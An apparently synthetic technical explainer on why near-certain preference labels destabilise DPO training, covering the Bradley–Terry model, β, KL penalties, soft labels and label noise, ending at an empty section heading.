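# Near-certain preference labels in direct preference optimisation: why they destabilise training and whether reweighting helps

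## Preference labels and the losses trained on them

Preference tuning is a late stage in the training of many chat assistants. Developers take a language model that can already follow instructions, collect judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better, and adjust the model to favour the better kind. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a widely used method for this, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning. It needs only the recorded comparisons, the model, and a frozen copy of the model from before training. However, most datasets record each preference as certain. Such a label sets no finite limit on how far training should separate the two responses, so the penalty for moving away from the frozen copy no longer keeps the model close to it. Several groups have proposed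 softening these labels or giving some pairs less weight.

### One pair, three probabilities

A prompt asks for a summary of a forum post, and a rater picks the first of two candidate summaries. If 80 in every 100 people who might have done the rating would have made the same choice, the preference probability, p*, is 0.8. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines p* this way, with all the randomness coming from which person happens to answer.

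The dataset contains only an estimate of p*, the label probability p̂, and with a single rating that estimate must be 1 or 0. If p* = 0.8, it is 1 four times in five and 0 the rest of the time. Even with a few more raters, p̂ is often 1. Three raters would all pick the first summary about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and five would do so about a third of the time. So p̂ = 1 is weak evidence that p* is near 1. Datasets also conventionally list the chosen response first, so a 0 is recorded as a 1 with the summaries swapped.

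A preference label is hard if p̂ = 1 and soft if p̂ is between 0.5 and 1. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes how to get a soft label by averaging M binary ratings, so that seven votes out of ten become 0.7. If ten raters per pair are too expensive, another language model can score the two responses and supply the probability.

In the human study that Rafailov and colleagues ran on forum-post summaries, raters agreed with each other 65% of the time when the summaries came from two well-matched models and 87% of the time when one model was clearly worse. Two independent raters agree with probability (p*)² + (1 − p*)², so if p* were the same for every pair within each comparison, these rates would imply p* values of roughly 0.77 and 0.93. Pairs differ, and raters may well be unanimous on some of them, but split preferences are ordinary, and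 a hard label does not record them.

The model being trained also implies a probability for the labelled preference, called the model probability, ρ, whose formula is derived below. A probability saturates when it gets so close to one that its log-odds are very large, and "saturation" can refer to either p̂ or ρ. A hard label saturates p̂ as soon as the rater chooses, while ρ starts training at 0.5 and rises only as the model changes.

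### Rewards and log-odds

To get from votes to a training objective, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each response y a single number, a reward r(y), and makes the chance of preferring one response depend only on the difference:

p*(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

All of this holds for one fixed prompt, which the notation omits. The assumption can fail, because one number per response cannot represent a population that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Adding the same constant to every response's reward changes no preference, so preferences determine the rewards only up to a constant, a fact that DPO uses.

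Turning the formula round gives the reward difference that a given preference probability implies. It is the log-odds, or logit, log(p/(1 − p)):

| Preference probability p | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 |

Raising the probability p from 0.5 to 0.9 takes 2.20 units of reward. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 takes slightly more, even though p changes by less than 0.01. The log-odds grow without limit as p approaches one.

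### The reference model and its penalty

The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a reward function to the comparisons and then trains the model to earn high reward. Unchecked, that second step tends to go wrong, because the learned reward is only accurate on text like the text that raters saw. So the objective includes a penalty for leaving the reference model π_ref, the frozen starting point:

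maximise over π: E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The average is over responses y that the model π generates. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over those responses. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as π moves probability to responses that π_ref considers unlikely. The number β, which Azar and colleagues write as τ, sets the weight of the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues note that the penalty keeps the model where the reward is reliable, preserves variety and stops the model collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

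This objective has an exact solution, and it takes three lines to find. Put the reward inside the logarithm:

E[r(y)] − β E[log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

= −β E[log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)) )]

= −β KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z,

where π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, and Z is the constant that makes these probabilities sum to one. Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is π = π*. In words: start from the reference model and multiply each response's probability by e^(r/β).

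A smaller β makes the optimal model respond more strongly to differences in reward. If one response has a reward one unit higher than another, the optimal model multiplies the odds of the first over the second by e^(1/β), which is about 7 when β = 0.5 and about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

### The DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues' step was to read the solution backwards. Any model is the optimum for some reward function, and solving for that reward gives

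r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Computing Z would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless for a language model. But Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there Z cancels. What remains is β times the log-ratio margin h:

h = log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)).

With y₁ as the chosen response, h measures how much more training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one. The model probability is then ρ = σ(βh), and fitting it to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss for one pair:

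L = −log σ(βh) = −log ρ.

DPO does not require a separate reward model or text generation during training. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, writing the reward in terms of the model loses no generality, because any preferences that Bradley–Terry can derive from a reward can also be derived from some model π. DPO's equivalence with RLHF depends on conditions set out by Azar and colleagues. The two methods share an optimum when Bradley–Terry fits the preferences perfectly and the RLHF reward is the best fit to them.

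The loss contains no explicit KL penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) accurately describes the KL constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model, but this constraint is weaker than it may sound. The reference model enters the loss only through h, computed on the two responses in each pair, so the loss does not measure how far the model has moved from the reference on text outside the dataset.

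### What one update does

Differentiating −log σ(βh) gives −β(1 − ρ) with respect to h. The reference probabilities are constants, so the full gradient for a pair is

∇L = −β · (1 − ρ) · [∇ log π(y₁) − ∇ log π(y₂)].

The bracket is the direction: training steps against the gradient, which raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. The factor 1 − ρ is the model's remaining error on the pair, large when the model ranks the responses wrongly and small once it ranks them confidently as labelled. The factor β scales everything. The product β(1 − ρ) is the gradient coefficient. (A reader who checks this against the appendix of the 2023 paper will find the two responses swapped in the loss there; the version in its main text is the right one.)

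Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without the factor 1 − ρ, and their sample outputs include one that repeats a single word. The factor depends on the model's current state, not on how strong the preference was. Two hard-labelled pairs, one with p* = 0.55 and one with p* = 0.99, receive the same coefficient whenever their margins are equal.

For example, a single pair with β = 0.1 starts with h = 0, ρ = 0.5 and a coefficient of 0.05, because the model equals its reference before training. If training raises h to 10, the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one become about 22,000 times what they were under the reference model. Yet βh is only 1, so ρ = σ(1) ≈ 0.73 and the coefficient is 0.1 × 0.27 ≈ 0.027, more than half its initial value. The change in odds is less extreme than it looks because these are probabilities of whole responses, and over a few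 hundred tokens a total shift of 10 is a slight change at each token.

### Why a larger β can mean more pressure or less

β enters the loss in one place and has two effects.

It fixes the margin that corresponds to a given probability. If many raters judged the same pair, the average loss would be lowest at ρ = p*, that is, at h = log(p*/(1 − p*))/β. For p* = 0.9 and β = 0.1 the margin is 22; for β = 0.5 it is 4.4. A larger β therefore keeps the trained model closer to its reference, just as a price on KL should. (A label of certainty asks for an infinite margin at any β.)

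It also multiplies every update. At the start of training the coefficient is exactly β/2, so a larger β means a harder initial push.

| β | Margin h at which ρ = 0.9 | Coefficient at h = 0 | Coefficient at h = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 110 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 0.050 | 0.027 |
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 0.250 | 0.003 |

At h = 0 the largest β pushes hardest. At h = 10 it pushes least, because ρ has already reached 0.99.

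Authors contradict each other about β depending on which of these effects they have in mind. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) write in *β-DPO* that lower values of β make updates aggressive and higher values make them conservative. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write in *SP2DPO* that larger values enforce stronger updates and smaller ones anchor the model more tightly to the reference. Both methods raise β when the responses clearly differ, but Wu, Xie and colleagues do so to make updates more cautious, and He, Zhou and colleagues do so to make them stronger.

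Wu and colleagues are right about where training would end up, and He and colleagues have it backwards. Real runs stop early, however, so speed also matters. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, measured both effects by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with plain stochastic gradient descent at several values of β, keeping everything else fixed. The size of the first gradient was proportional to β to within about 2%. The distance the model moved from its reference rose and then fell as β increased. The model barely moved at β = 0.0005, reached a KL of 0.83 per token at 0.002, and reached only 0.54 at 0.01.

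Kruzhilov explains the hump by supposing that a pair effectively stops influencing training once its coefficient falls below some tolerance ε. Setting β(1 − ρ) = ε gives a final margin of (1/β) log(β/ε − 1). If β is below 2ε, the coefficient starts below ε and the margin doesn't grow. The margin peaks near β = 4.6ε and then declines. In his runs ε was about 0.0006, so He and colleagues' reading held only for β below about 0.003, far under the default of 0.1 in the original DPO paper. The peak should shift with the learning rate and the length of training, since ε stands in for both. The evidence comes from one author's experiments on small models with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, but the mechanism itself follows from the chain rule and is hard to dispute.

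The optimiser partly hides β's effect on the size of the gradient. AdamW, which is usually used for language models, divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so a constant multiplier such as β largely cancels. RMSprop, which Rafailov and colleagues used, does the same. This is probably why so many papers treat β only as a limit on how far the model moves from the reference model, and at ordinary values of β their results are consistent with that view. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), lowering β from 0.20 to 0.05 raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's margin on the first token of its answers from 3.79 to 4.07 and made its confidence less well calibrated. In *GAW-PO* (2026), standard DPO scored best on average at β of about 0.02 and deteriorated sharply below that.

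The loss curve is also an unreliable way to compare runs at different β, because the loss depends on β and h only through their product. Kruzhilov trained one model with β = 0.01 and another with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but their KL divergences from the reference model differed by a factor of about three. Their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model judges the answers, differed by about 14 percentage points.

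## What the mathematics says a certain label demands

A hard label sets p̂ to one, where the log-odds are infinite. Azar and colleagues worked out the consequences by writing the training objective in terms of preference probabilities, without a reward function. They conclude that the KL penalty weakens as preferences approach certainty and has no effect once they reach it. Later theory confirms this for an ideal optimiser that can set every pair's margin freely. Optimisers in real training cannot do this, and most of the open questions come from that difference.

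### An objective written in preferences

Azar and colleagues call their family of objectives ΨPO. It needs a source of rival responses, μ, which is normally whatever model generated the dataset, and a non-decreasing function Ψ that turns a probability into a score. The objective is

maximise over π: E[Ψ(p*(y beats y′))] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π generates y and μ generates the rival y′. If a share p of raters would prefer y to y′, then y scores Ψ(p) against that rival. The KL term is the same as in RLHF.

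Averaging over rivals leaves one number per response, g(y) = E[Ψ(p*(y beats y′))], and g sits exactly where the reward sat in the RLHF objective. The earlier solution therefore carries over:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(g(y)/β) / Z,

and the optimal margin between two responses is h = (g(y₁) − g(y₂))/β.

Now let Ψ be the log-odds, Ψ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). If Bradley–Terry holds, then p* = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), and taking log-odds undoes the σ:

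g(y) = E[r(y) − r(y′)] = r(y) − E[r(y′)].

The last term is the same for every y, so it doesn't change the optimum. ΨPO with log-odds therefore has the same optimal policy as RLHF with the true reward. DPO shares that optimum, so under Bradley–Terry anything odd about the log-odds objective applies to both RLHF and DPO.

If preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds objective generally has a different optimum from RLHF and DPO, which still agree with each other. Azar and colleagues prove that, for any preferences, DPO's optimum is the RLHF optimum for the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward, provided that such a reward exists. No best-fitting reward exists when the loss keeps falling as some rewards go to infinity, which happens readily with hard labels.

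### The slope near certainty

The derivative of log(p/(1 − p)) is 1/p + 1/(1 − p), which simplifies to 1/(p(1 − p)).

| Preference probability p | Slope of the log-odds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 101 |
| 0.999 | 1,001 |

If 10,000 raters vote, raising a response's total from 5,000 to 6,000 votes increases its score by 0.41. Raising the total from 9,900 to 9,933 increases the score by the same amount, so this objective gives an optimiser equal incentive to make either change.

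Azar and colleagues say only that this may be undesirable, and it can be defended. If votes reflect differences in quality through Bradley–Terry, a 99.9% preference implies a much larger difference than a 99% preference does, and the score should reflect that. But a larger score difference helps only if p* is known accurately near one. Even with 100 ratings per pair, which nobody collects for a preference dataset of ordinary size, raters are unanimous about 90% of the time when p* = 0.999 and 37% of the time when p* = 0.99.

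### Two responses and an even reference model

Suppose there are only two responses and the reference model gives each a probability of one half. The optimal margin is log(p/(1 − p))/β, so the optimal policy's odds of picking the winner are (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

| p | Winner's share at β = 10 | Winner's share at β = 1 | Optimal margin h at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 55% | 90% | 22 |
| 0.99 | 61% | 99% | 46 |
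| 0.999 | 67% | 99.9% | 69 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | infinite |

β = 10 is a very strong penalty, and for every p below one it works: the policy stays fairly close to even. At p = 0.999999 the winner's share is still only 80%. Reaching 99% would take a preference with odds of about 10²⁰ to one. At p = 1 the share jumps to 100%, for this β and any other.

The jump occurs because the penalty has a maximum and the score doesn't. Always picking the winner has a KL divergence of log 2 from an even reference, so the penalty at β = 10 is 6.9. If p = 0.99 and μ is also even, going from picking the winner half the time to always picking it raises the expected score by only 2.3, so the optimal policy picks the winner much less than always. If p = 1, the gain is infinite. For a long text y, the maximum penalty is −β log π_ref(y), which is much larger but still finite if the reference model could produce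 y.

At β = 0.1, a common setting, a preference of 0.9 already makes the two-response optimum almost deterministic, with the loser's share below one in a billion. Certainty therefore adds almost nothing to the winner's share, but it makes the target margin infinite. A target of 69 multiplies the odds by about 10³⁰, but training could in principle reach it and stop.

For a hard label, widening the gap always lowers the DPO loss too, because the derivative of the loss with respect to h, −β(1 − ρ), is negative at every finite margin. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that the best predictor under this loss is the log-odds, which is infinite where the preference is certain. They assume preferences strictly between zero and one in their main theorems and leave the certain case to future work.

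Hardly any of that margin is needed to rank the responses. Wills and colleagues define an accuracy measure that counts how often the model gives the preferred response a higher probability, relative to the other one, than the reference model does. Any margin above zero in favour of the majority's choice maximises this measure. The logistic loss pushes the margin higher because it fits a probability and not just an ordering.

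Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) show in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that, for datasets with one label per pair, the minimiser of the DPO loss doesn't depend on the reference model at any β, which agrees with Azar and colleagues. They extend this result to f-DPO, which replaces KL with other measures of divergence, so changing the divergence doesn't fix the problem. But when every preference lies strictly between zero and one, they show that DPO's optimum does move towards the reference model as β grows.

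### How split opinion turns into certainty

Azar and colleagues' argument holds even if true unanimity is rare. If p* = 0.8, all n raters choose the better response with probability 0.8ⁿ, so about 11% of such pairs would look certain with ten ratings each. With one rating each, about 20% would have an infinite target in favour of the worse response. Azar and colleagues expect the resulting overfitting to be substantial for language models, because the space of prompts and responses is large.

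Certain labels don't always imply infinite rewards. Suppose A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, once each. All three labels are certain, yet the best Bradley–Terry fit gives the three responses equal rewards, because fitting one label better makes the overall fit to the other two worse by a larger amount. Rewards grow without bound only when some group of responses won every comparison it had with responses outside the group. In a dataset with one pair per prompt, the chosen response always meets this condition by itself, because it won its only comparison.

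The infinite target also depends on the model being able to set each pair's margin separately, but a language model uses the same weights for all pairs. If 1,000 similar pairs each have p* = 0.8, about 800 labels will point one way and 200 the other. If the model cannot tell these pairs apart, the loss is lowest at about ρ = 0.8, as it would be with soft labels.

Wills and colleagues prove a related theorem for rewards clipped to lie between −B and B and fitted to ordinary hard labels. It bounds how far the fitted model's loss exceeds the best possible. Part of the bound covers the network's limited capacity and the failure of the Bradley–Terry model. The rest is estimation error, including a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of labels but grows roughly in proportion to B. The guarantee therefore weakens as the permitted margin grows, and disappears if the margin is unlimited.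 On this account, hard labels do harm to the extent that a model can memorise individual pairs.

### Whether a reward model protects two-stage training

RLHF fits its reward model to the same hard labels with the same logistic loss, so in theory its rewards should also be infinite. Azar and colleagues argue that they stay finite in practice because developers regularise reward models, which leaves the rewards underfitted. The KL penalty in the next stage then only has to counter a finite reward. DPO skips the reward model and loses this protection. They support the argument with earlier work on regularising rewards, not with an experiment of their own.

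The argument that an underfitted reward model protects RLHF in a way DPO lacks holds only if reward models stop training at smaller gaps than DPO does, or if limiting the fit affects a reward model and a DPO policy differently. Suppose that a reward model stops training with a gap of 3 between two responses, which is about 95% confidence. The RLHF optimum then has a margin h of 30 at β = 0.1 and 6 at β = 0.5, so β still controls the margin. If DPO stops when ρ reaches the same 95%, then βh = 3, and h is again 30 or 6. The two methods agree on that pair because an early-stopped DPO model is itself an underfitted reward model.

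Hard labels plausibly affect RLHF differently from DPO. Once the reward model is frozen, training the policy for longer cannot widen the reward gap, whereas in DPO every extra step on a hard label can widen it. RLHF's KL penalty also applies to whatever text the policy generates.

Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested part of this by training a three-response toy model with DPO and again with RLHF using the optimal reward, with the same weight-decay penalty added to both. The two policies coincided without the penalty and moved further apart as it grew, which fits the paper's proof that the two optima can differ once a constraint applies. However, the preferences in this test were not certain and no one had to fit a reward model, so it doesn't show that RLHF ends up safer. Neither paper reports a direct test, which would fit a reward model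 and a DPO model to the same hard labels, equally closely, and compare how far the final policies moved.

β does still matter when people run DPO on real data, despite the result that certain labels make it irrelevant. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C2-DPO*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, at several values of β. They estimated the KL divergence from 32 sampled responses per test prompt, and it fell as β rose. Hu, Kong and colleagues attribute such behaviour to implicit constraints on training, early stopping among them. That agrees with Kruzhilov's account, in which a pair stops influencing training at a finite margin that depends on β. But the stopping point then comes from the training schedule and has nothing to do with how strong the preference was.

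With hard labels, the DPO optimum does not depend on the reference model, and a model stays near the reference because training ends before reaching the optimum. This is the reverse of what Raheja and Pochhi (2026) write in their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution and not during optimisation.

### A penalty on the recorded responses only

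In the two-response example, reducing the loser's probability to zero raises the winner's to one. But a language model can produce many other responses, and the margin constrains only the two being compared. Azar and colleagues make this point about their own loss, using a third response that never appears in the data, and it applies equally to DPO. With p = 0.99, β = 10 and a reference model that gives the two compared responses equal probability, the loss fixes the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's at 1.58. Probabilities of 61%, 39% and 0% for the three responses satisfy this, and so do 6.1%, 3.9% and 90%.

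Asadi and colleagues take this further. They replace the KL penalty with one that sums π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the recorded responses alone. For a recorded response the optimum is then

π(y) = π_ref(y) e^((r(y) − λ)/β − 1),

where λ is the constant that makes all the probabilities sum to one. In the ratio of two recorded responses λ and the −1 cancel, which leaves the same relation that DPO was built on. The DPO loss therefore follows from this narrower penalty just as well as from the full one.

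At the narrower penalty's optimum, λ is at least as large as the highest reward among unrecorded responses. A recorded response that is no better than the best unrecorded one therefore gets at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its reference probability. Strangely, this applies to chosen responses as well as rejected ones. With two recorded responses per prompt, some unrecorded response will nearly always be at least as good as the chosen one.

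This shows that nothing in the loss prevents DPO training from lowering both probabilities. It doesn't prove that training must do so, since the full KL penalty leads to the same loss and has no such optimum, but Asadi and colleagues saw the combined log-probability of the two responses fall sharply in their runs. They suggest, reasonably, that the data do little to push a model towards text quite unlike the recorded responses, which would explain why β still controls the measured KL. The infinite target set by a hard label therefore doesn't require the model to always produce the chosen response. It requires only that the rejected response become vanishingly unlikely compared with the chosen one, which can happen while the probabilities of both fall.

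### Faults that soft labels would leave

According to some recent theory, DPO has problems even when every preference is uncertain and the data are unlimited. Better labels would not help in these cases.

DPO sets its target relative to the reference model, however good that model already is. If p* = 0.9 and the reference model already favours the winner by nine to one, the optimum at β = 1 favours it by 81 to one. Hu and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions and for a broad class of losses on the margin, training that improves the model on prompts where the reference is poor also shifts it on prompts where the reference was ideal, meaning that its probabilities were in proportion to the raters' preferences. The RLHF optimum has the same property, and a developer who only wants the popular response more often may not consider it a fault.

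In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) drop the assumption that the model can represent any distribution over responses. DPO then finds the closest reward that the model can express, and which reward is closest depends on how often each pair appears in the data. In their example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The model has a single parameter θ, gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, and starts at θ = 0. Most comparisons are between the first response and the third.

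Since the first response usually beats the third, DPO raises θ, which lowers the probability of the second response, the best of the three. If comparisons of the first and third completely dominate the data and β = 10, θ settles at 0.1 and the average reward falls from 1 to about 0.97. Two-stage RLHF with the true reward could not end with a lower average reward than it started with. The general analysis applies to large β, where the model stays near its reference. The example would be far worse with only hard-labelled comparisons of the first and third, because θ would grow without limit and the probability of the best response would fall towards zero.

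Wills and colleagues measure how badly a set of preferences violates Bradley–Terry by adding up log-odds around a triangle of responses. If A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.9, then Bradley–Terry implies that A beats C with probability 0.988, and the log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A sum to zero. If A actually beats C with probability 0.9, the sum is 2.2, and if the probability is 0.999, the sum is −2.5. Exceeding the implied probability by about one percentage point therefore changes the sum more than falling short of it by about nine, because log-odds change steeply near certainty.

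The mean square of this sum, divided by 24, is an upper bound on the extra loss that even an unlimited network can have. The extra loss also has a lower bound, but it shrinks quickly as preferences approach certainty. When probabilities can reach 0.99, the two bounds differ by a factor of 2,500, so the theory is least informative for the strongest preferences.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a more sweeping claim in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, that the two methods share an objective only if the RLHF optimum gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one for every pair. This may fail if the reference model strongly favours the rejected response. The condition looks unnecessary. Suppose that the reference model makes the rejected response 100 times as likely as the chosen one, with p* = 0.9 and β = 1. The RLHF optimum multiplies the chosen response's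 odds by nine, which leaves the rejected one about 11 times as likely. DPO with accurate label probabilities has its minimum at h = log 9, which gives the same policy. The derivation uses only the change from the reference model, so it doesn't matter which response ends up more likely.

Yang and colleagues are right that the DPO loss can fall while the model still prefers the rejected response. But in this example the methods differ because the label is hard. A hard label has no finite optimal margin, so DPO would reverse the ranking if run for long enough, while RLHF with the true reward would stay at 11 to one.

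### Another Ψ in the surveys

Azar and colleagues' remedy is a bounded Ψ, and their choice, Ψ(p) = p, gives the method called IPO. In their survey, Raheja and Pochhi attribute ΨPO to Azar and colleagues but use Ψ for a different function, a loss on the scaled margin z = βh.

| | Azar and colleagues | Raheja and Pochhi |
|---|---|---|
| Input to Ψ | a preference probability, from 0 to 1 | the scaled margin z, any real number |
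| Role | a non-decreasing score to maximise | a convex loss to minimise |
| Ψ for DPO | log(p/(1 − p)) | −log σ(z) |
| Ψ for IPO | p | (z − 1)² |

The advice to bound Ψ makes sense only under the original definition. IPO's score p never exceeds one, but its squared loss on the margin is unbounded. Hu, Kong and colleagues also study a general loss on the margin, written with a lower-case ψ, but they define it as their own and don't call it ΨPO.

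## How large the updates are during training

A near-certain preference label hardly changes the size of a DPO update at any one step. Its main effect is that the updates go on for longer. Each update stays finite even when the target margin is infinite, so near-certain labels are unlikely to explain the exploding gradients that several papers on DPO describe.

### A ceiling of β

In the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derived, a pair's coefficient β(1 − ρ) is between zero and β, because ρ lies strictly between zero and one. The coefficient starts at β/2, shrinks as the model fits the label, and rises above β/2 only if the model comes to rank the two responses against the label.

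With a soft label p̂, training can minimise −p̂ log ρ − (1 − p̂) log(1 − ρ). The coefficient is then β(p̂ − ρ), which *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* lists beside the hard-label form. Because the coefficient is linear in p̂, raising a label from 0.99 to 1 adds only 0.01β to it, even though the target log-odds rise from 4.6 to infinity. The steep slope 1/(p(1 − p)) from the ΨPO analysis describes how a score varies with p*. Training changes ρ, not p*, so this slope doesn't enter the update.

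β caps the coefficient but not the whole gradient, which also contains the difference between the two log-probability gradients. The length of that difference depends on the network and tends to grow with the length of the responses. A pair of long responses can therefore produce a large gradient, but it would do so with a soft label too.

A developer can remove the ceiling by multiplying each pair's loss by a weight that grows with the reward gap between the responses. If the weight is the log-odds of the label, it is 2.2 at p̂ = 0.9, 6.9 at p̂ = 0.999 and infinite at p̂ = 1, so the coefficient has no upper limit. Raising β for clear-cut pairs, as β-DPO and SP2DPO do, can instead shrink the coefficient once the margin has grown. At β = 0.1 and a margin of 10, the coefficient is 0.027. Multiplying the loss by five raises it to 0.13, whereas multiplying β by five lowers it to 0.003. The geometric-averaging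 method multiplies the margin by 2p̂ − 1, which never exceeds one, so any larger updates must come from the higher β its developers use.

### Hard labels keep pushing

The table gives the coefficient divided by β for a hard label and for a soft label of 0.9. A negative value means the update narrows the margin.

| ρ | p̂ = 1 | p̂ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
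| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.09 |

The two labels produce similar updates until ρ approaches 0.9. At ρ = 0.9, the soft label's coefficient is zero, while the hard label's is still 0.1. Above that point the soft label pulls the model back, and above ρ = 0.95 its coefficient is larger in absolute size than the hard label's. The hard label's updates in this range are smaller, but they all push the model in the same direction.

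How far they carry the model depends on the number of steps. Suppose that plain gradient descent trains on one pair with a fixed learning rate, and that the difference between the log-probability gradients keeps a constant length. Each step then raises βh in proportion to 1 − ρ = 1/(1 + e^(βh)). Starting from zero, βh after t steps satisfies

βh + e^(βh) = 1 + ct,

where c collects the constants. Reaching ρ = 0.99 takes about ten times as many steps as reaching 0.9, and reaching 0.999 takes about ten times as many again. The margin grows for ever, but only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps.

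The updates persist because DPO combines a hard label with a logistic loss. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) also trains on hard-labelled pairs, but it uses a ranking loss. *As Simple as Fine-Tuning* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods and shows that the coefficient of this ranking loss is constant until the gap in log-probability reaches a chosen size, and zero afterwards. Under that loss, a hard label therefore stops producing updates once the gap reaches that size.

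Mao and colleagues also point out that the DPO coefficient shrinks very slowly when two responses are nearly identical, as they often are in mathematics data. In their example, two worked sums differ in one token, and the model gives the correct digit a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.05. The gap in log-probability is 2.8 in the natural logarithms that DPO uses (the paper gives 1.2, which is the base-10 figure). If the reference model favoured neither digit, then h = 2.8 and, at β = 0.1, the coefficient is 0.043. That is only about a seventh below its starting value of 0.05, although the model has nearly learned the sum.

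For ρ to reach 0.9 on this pair, the odds of the correct digit over the wrong one would have to be about 3.5 billion to one. A soft label of 0.9 trains ρ towards exactly that value, so the wrong digit's probability would still collapse. A larger β would prevent the collapse, but Mao and colleagues warn that it may cause underfitting on pairs with less overlap.

### Labels that the model has learned to contradict

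A label can go against the majority's preference because the rater made a mistake or held a minority view. DPO treats it like any other hard label, so its coefficient is β/2 at the start of training. The coefficient approaches β only after the model has learned from other pairs to favour the response that this label marks as worse. Softening the label does little at that point. With ρ = 0.1, lowering p̂ from 1 to 0.9 reduces the coefficient from 0.9β to 0.8β.

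Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, work out how much a wrong label changes the gradient. Write the loss as f(βh). Swapping the two responses changes h to −h, so the gradients are

correct label: f′(βh) · β∇h

flipped label: −f′(−βh) · β∇h

flipped minus correct: −[f′(βh) + f′(−βh)] · β∇h.

For DPO, f′(z) = −(1 − σ(z)). Since σ(z) and σ(−z) add up to one, the square bracket is always −1, and the difference is β∇h at every margin. If ρ = 0.9 for the correct preference, a correct label widens the margin with a coefficient of 0.1β and a flipped one narrows it with 0.9β. If ρ = 0.5, both coefficients are 0.5β. The total is β in both cases. (The vector ∇h does change as the model trains, so only the scalar factor is constant.)

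The result holds because the coefficient is linear in the label, and it is not specific to DPO. For IPO the bracket is −2 at every margin, even though IPO's individual gradients are unbounded. For SLiC it is −2 at small margins and −1 at large ones.

With noisy data, the gradient from correct labels therefore fades as training proceeds, but the error from flipped labels does not. In the earlier example of 1,000 similar pairs, 200 of which have flipped labels, the correct labels contribute 400β in total at ρ = 0.5 and the flipped ones contribute 100β in the opposite direction. At ρ = 0.8 both sides contribute 160β, and training stalls there if the model can't tell the pairs apart.

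If the model can fit each pair separately, it goes on to do so. Once the 800 correct pairs reach ρ = 0.99, they contribute only 8β in total. If the model still ranks the 200 flipped pairs in line with the majority, and with equal confidence, those pairs contribute 198β, or 96% of the total, so from then on the model is mostly memorising wrong labels.

Zhu and colleagues derive a condition under which giving noisy pairs slightly less weight is sure to reduce the error in the gradient. With uniform noise, the share of flipped labels must exceed the average of 1 − ρ over correctly labelled pairs. At the start of training that average is 0.5, so the condition fails for any noise rate below one half, and lowering the weights removes more correct signal than noise. With 20% of labels flipped, the condition holds once ρ on the correct pairs averages above 0.8. This is a reason not to apply the same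 noise correction throughout training.

The paper's experiments are consistent with this account but don't test it closely. On Anthropic's dialogue data, a GPT judge preferred DPO's answers 59.3% of the time when Zhu and colleagues had flipped 20% of the labels, 56.8% at 30% and 53.4% at 40%. In a smaller test, they grouped 128 pairs by how clearly the starting model separated the two responses. A reward model's preference matched the recorded label on 82.8% of the clear pairs and 59.4% of the unclear ones, yet DPO reduced the loss at nearly the same rate in both groups over 30 steps. The similar rates are consistent with memorisation, but memorisation would be expected with only 128 pairs.

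Zhu and colleagues cite an estimate that between 20% and 40% of labels in common preference datasets are wrong. Some of these labels must reflect ordinary disagreement between raters. At p* = 0.77, roughly the value implied by agreement rates for summaries from two well-matched models, a single rater disagrees with the majority 23% of the time.

### Derivatives with respect to the rejected probability

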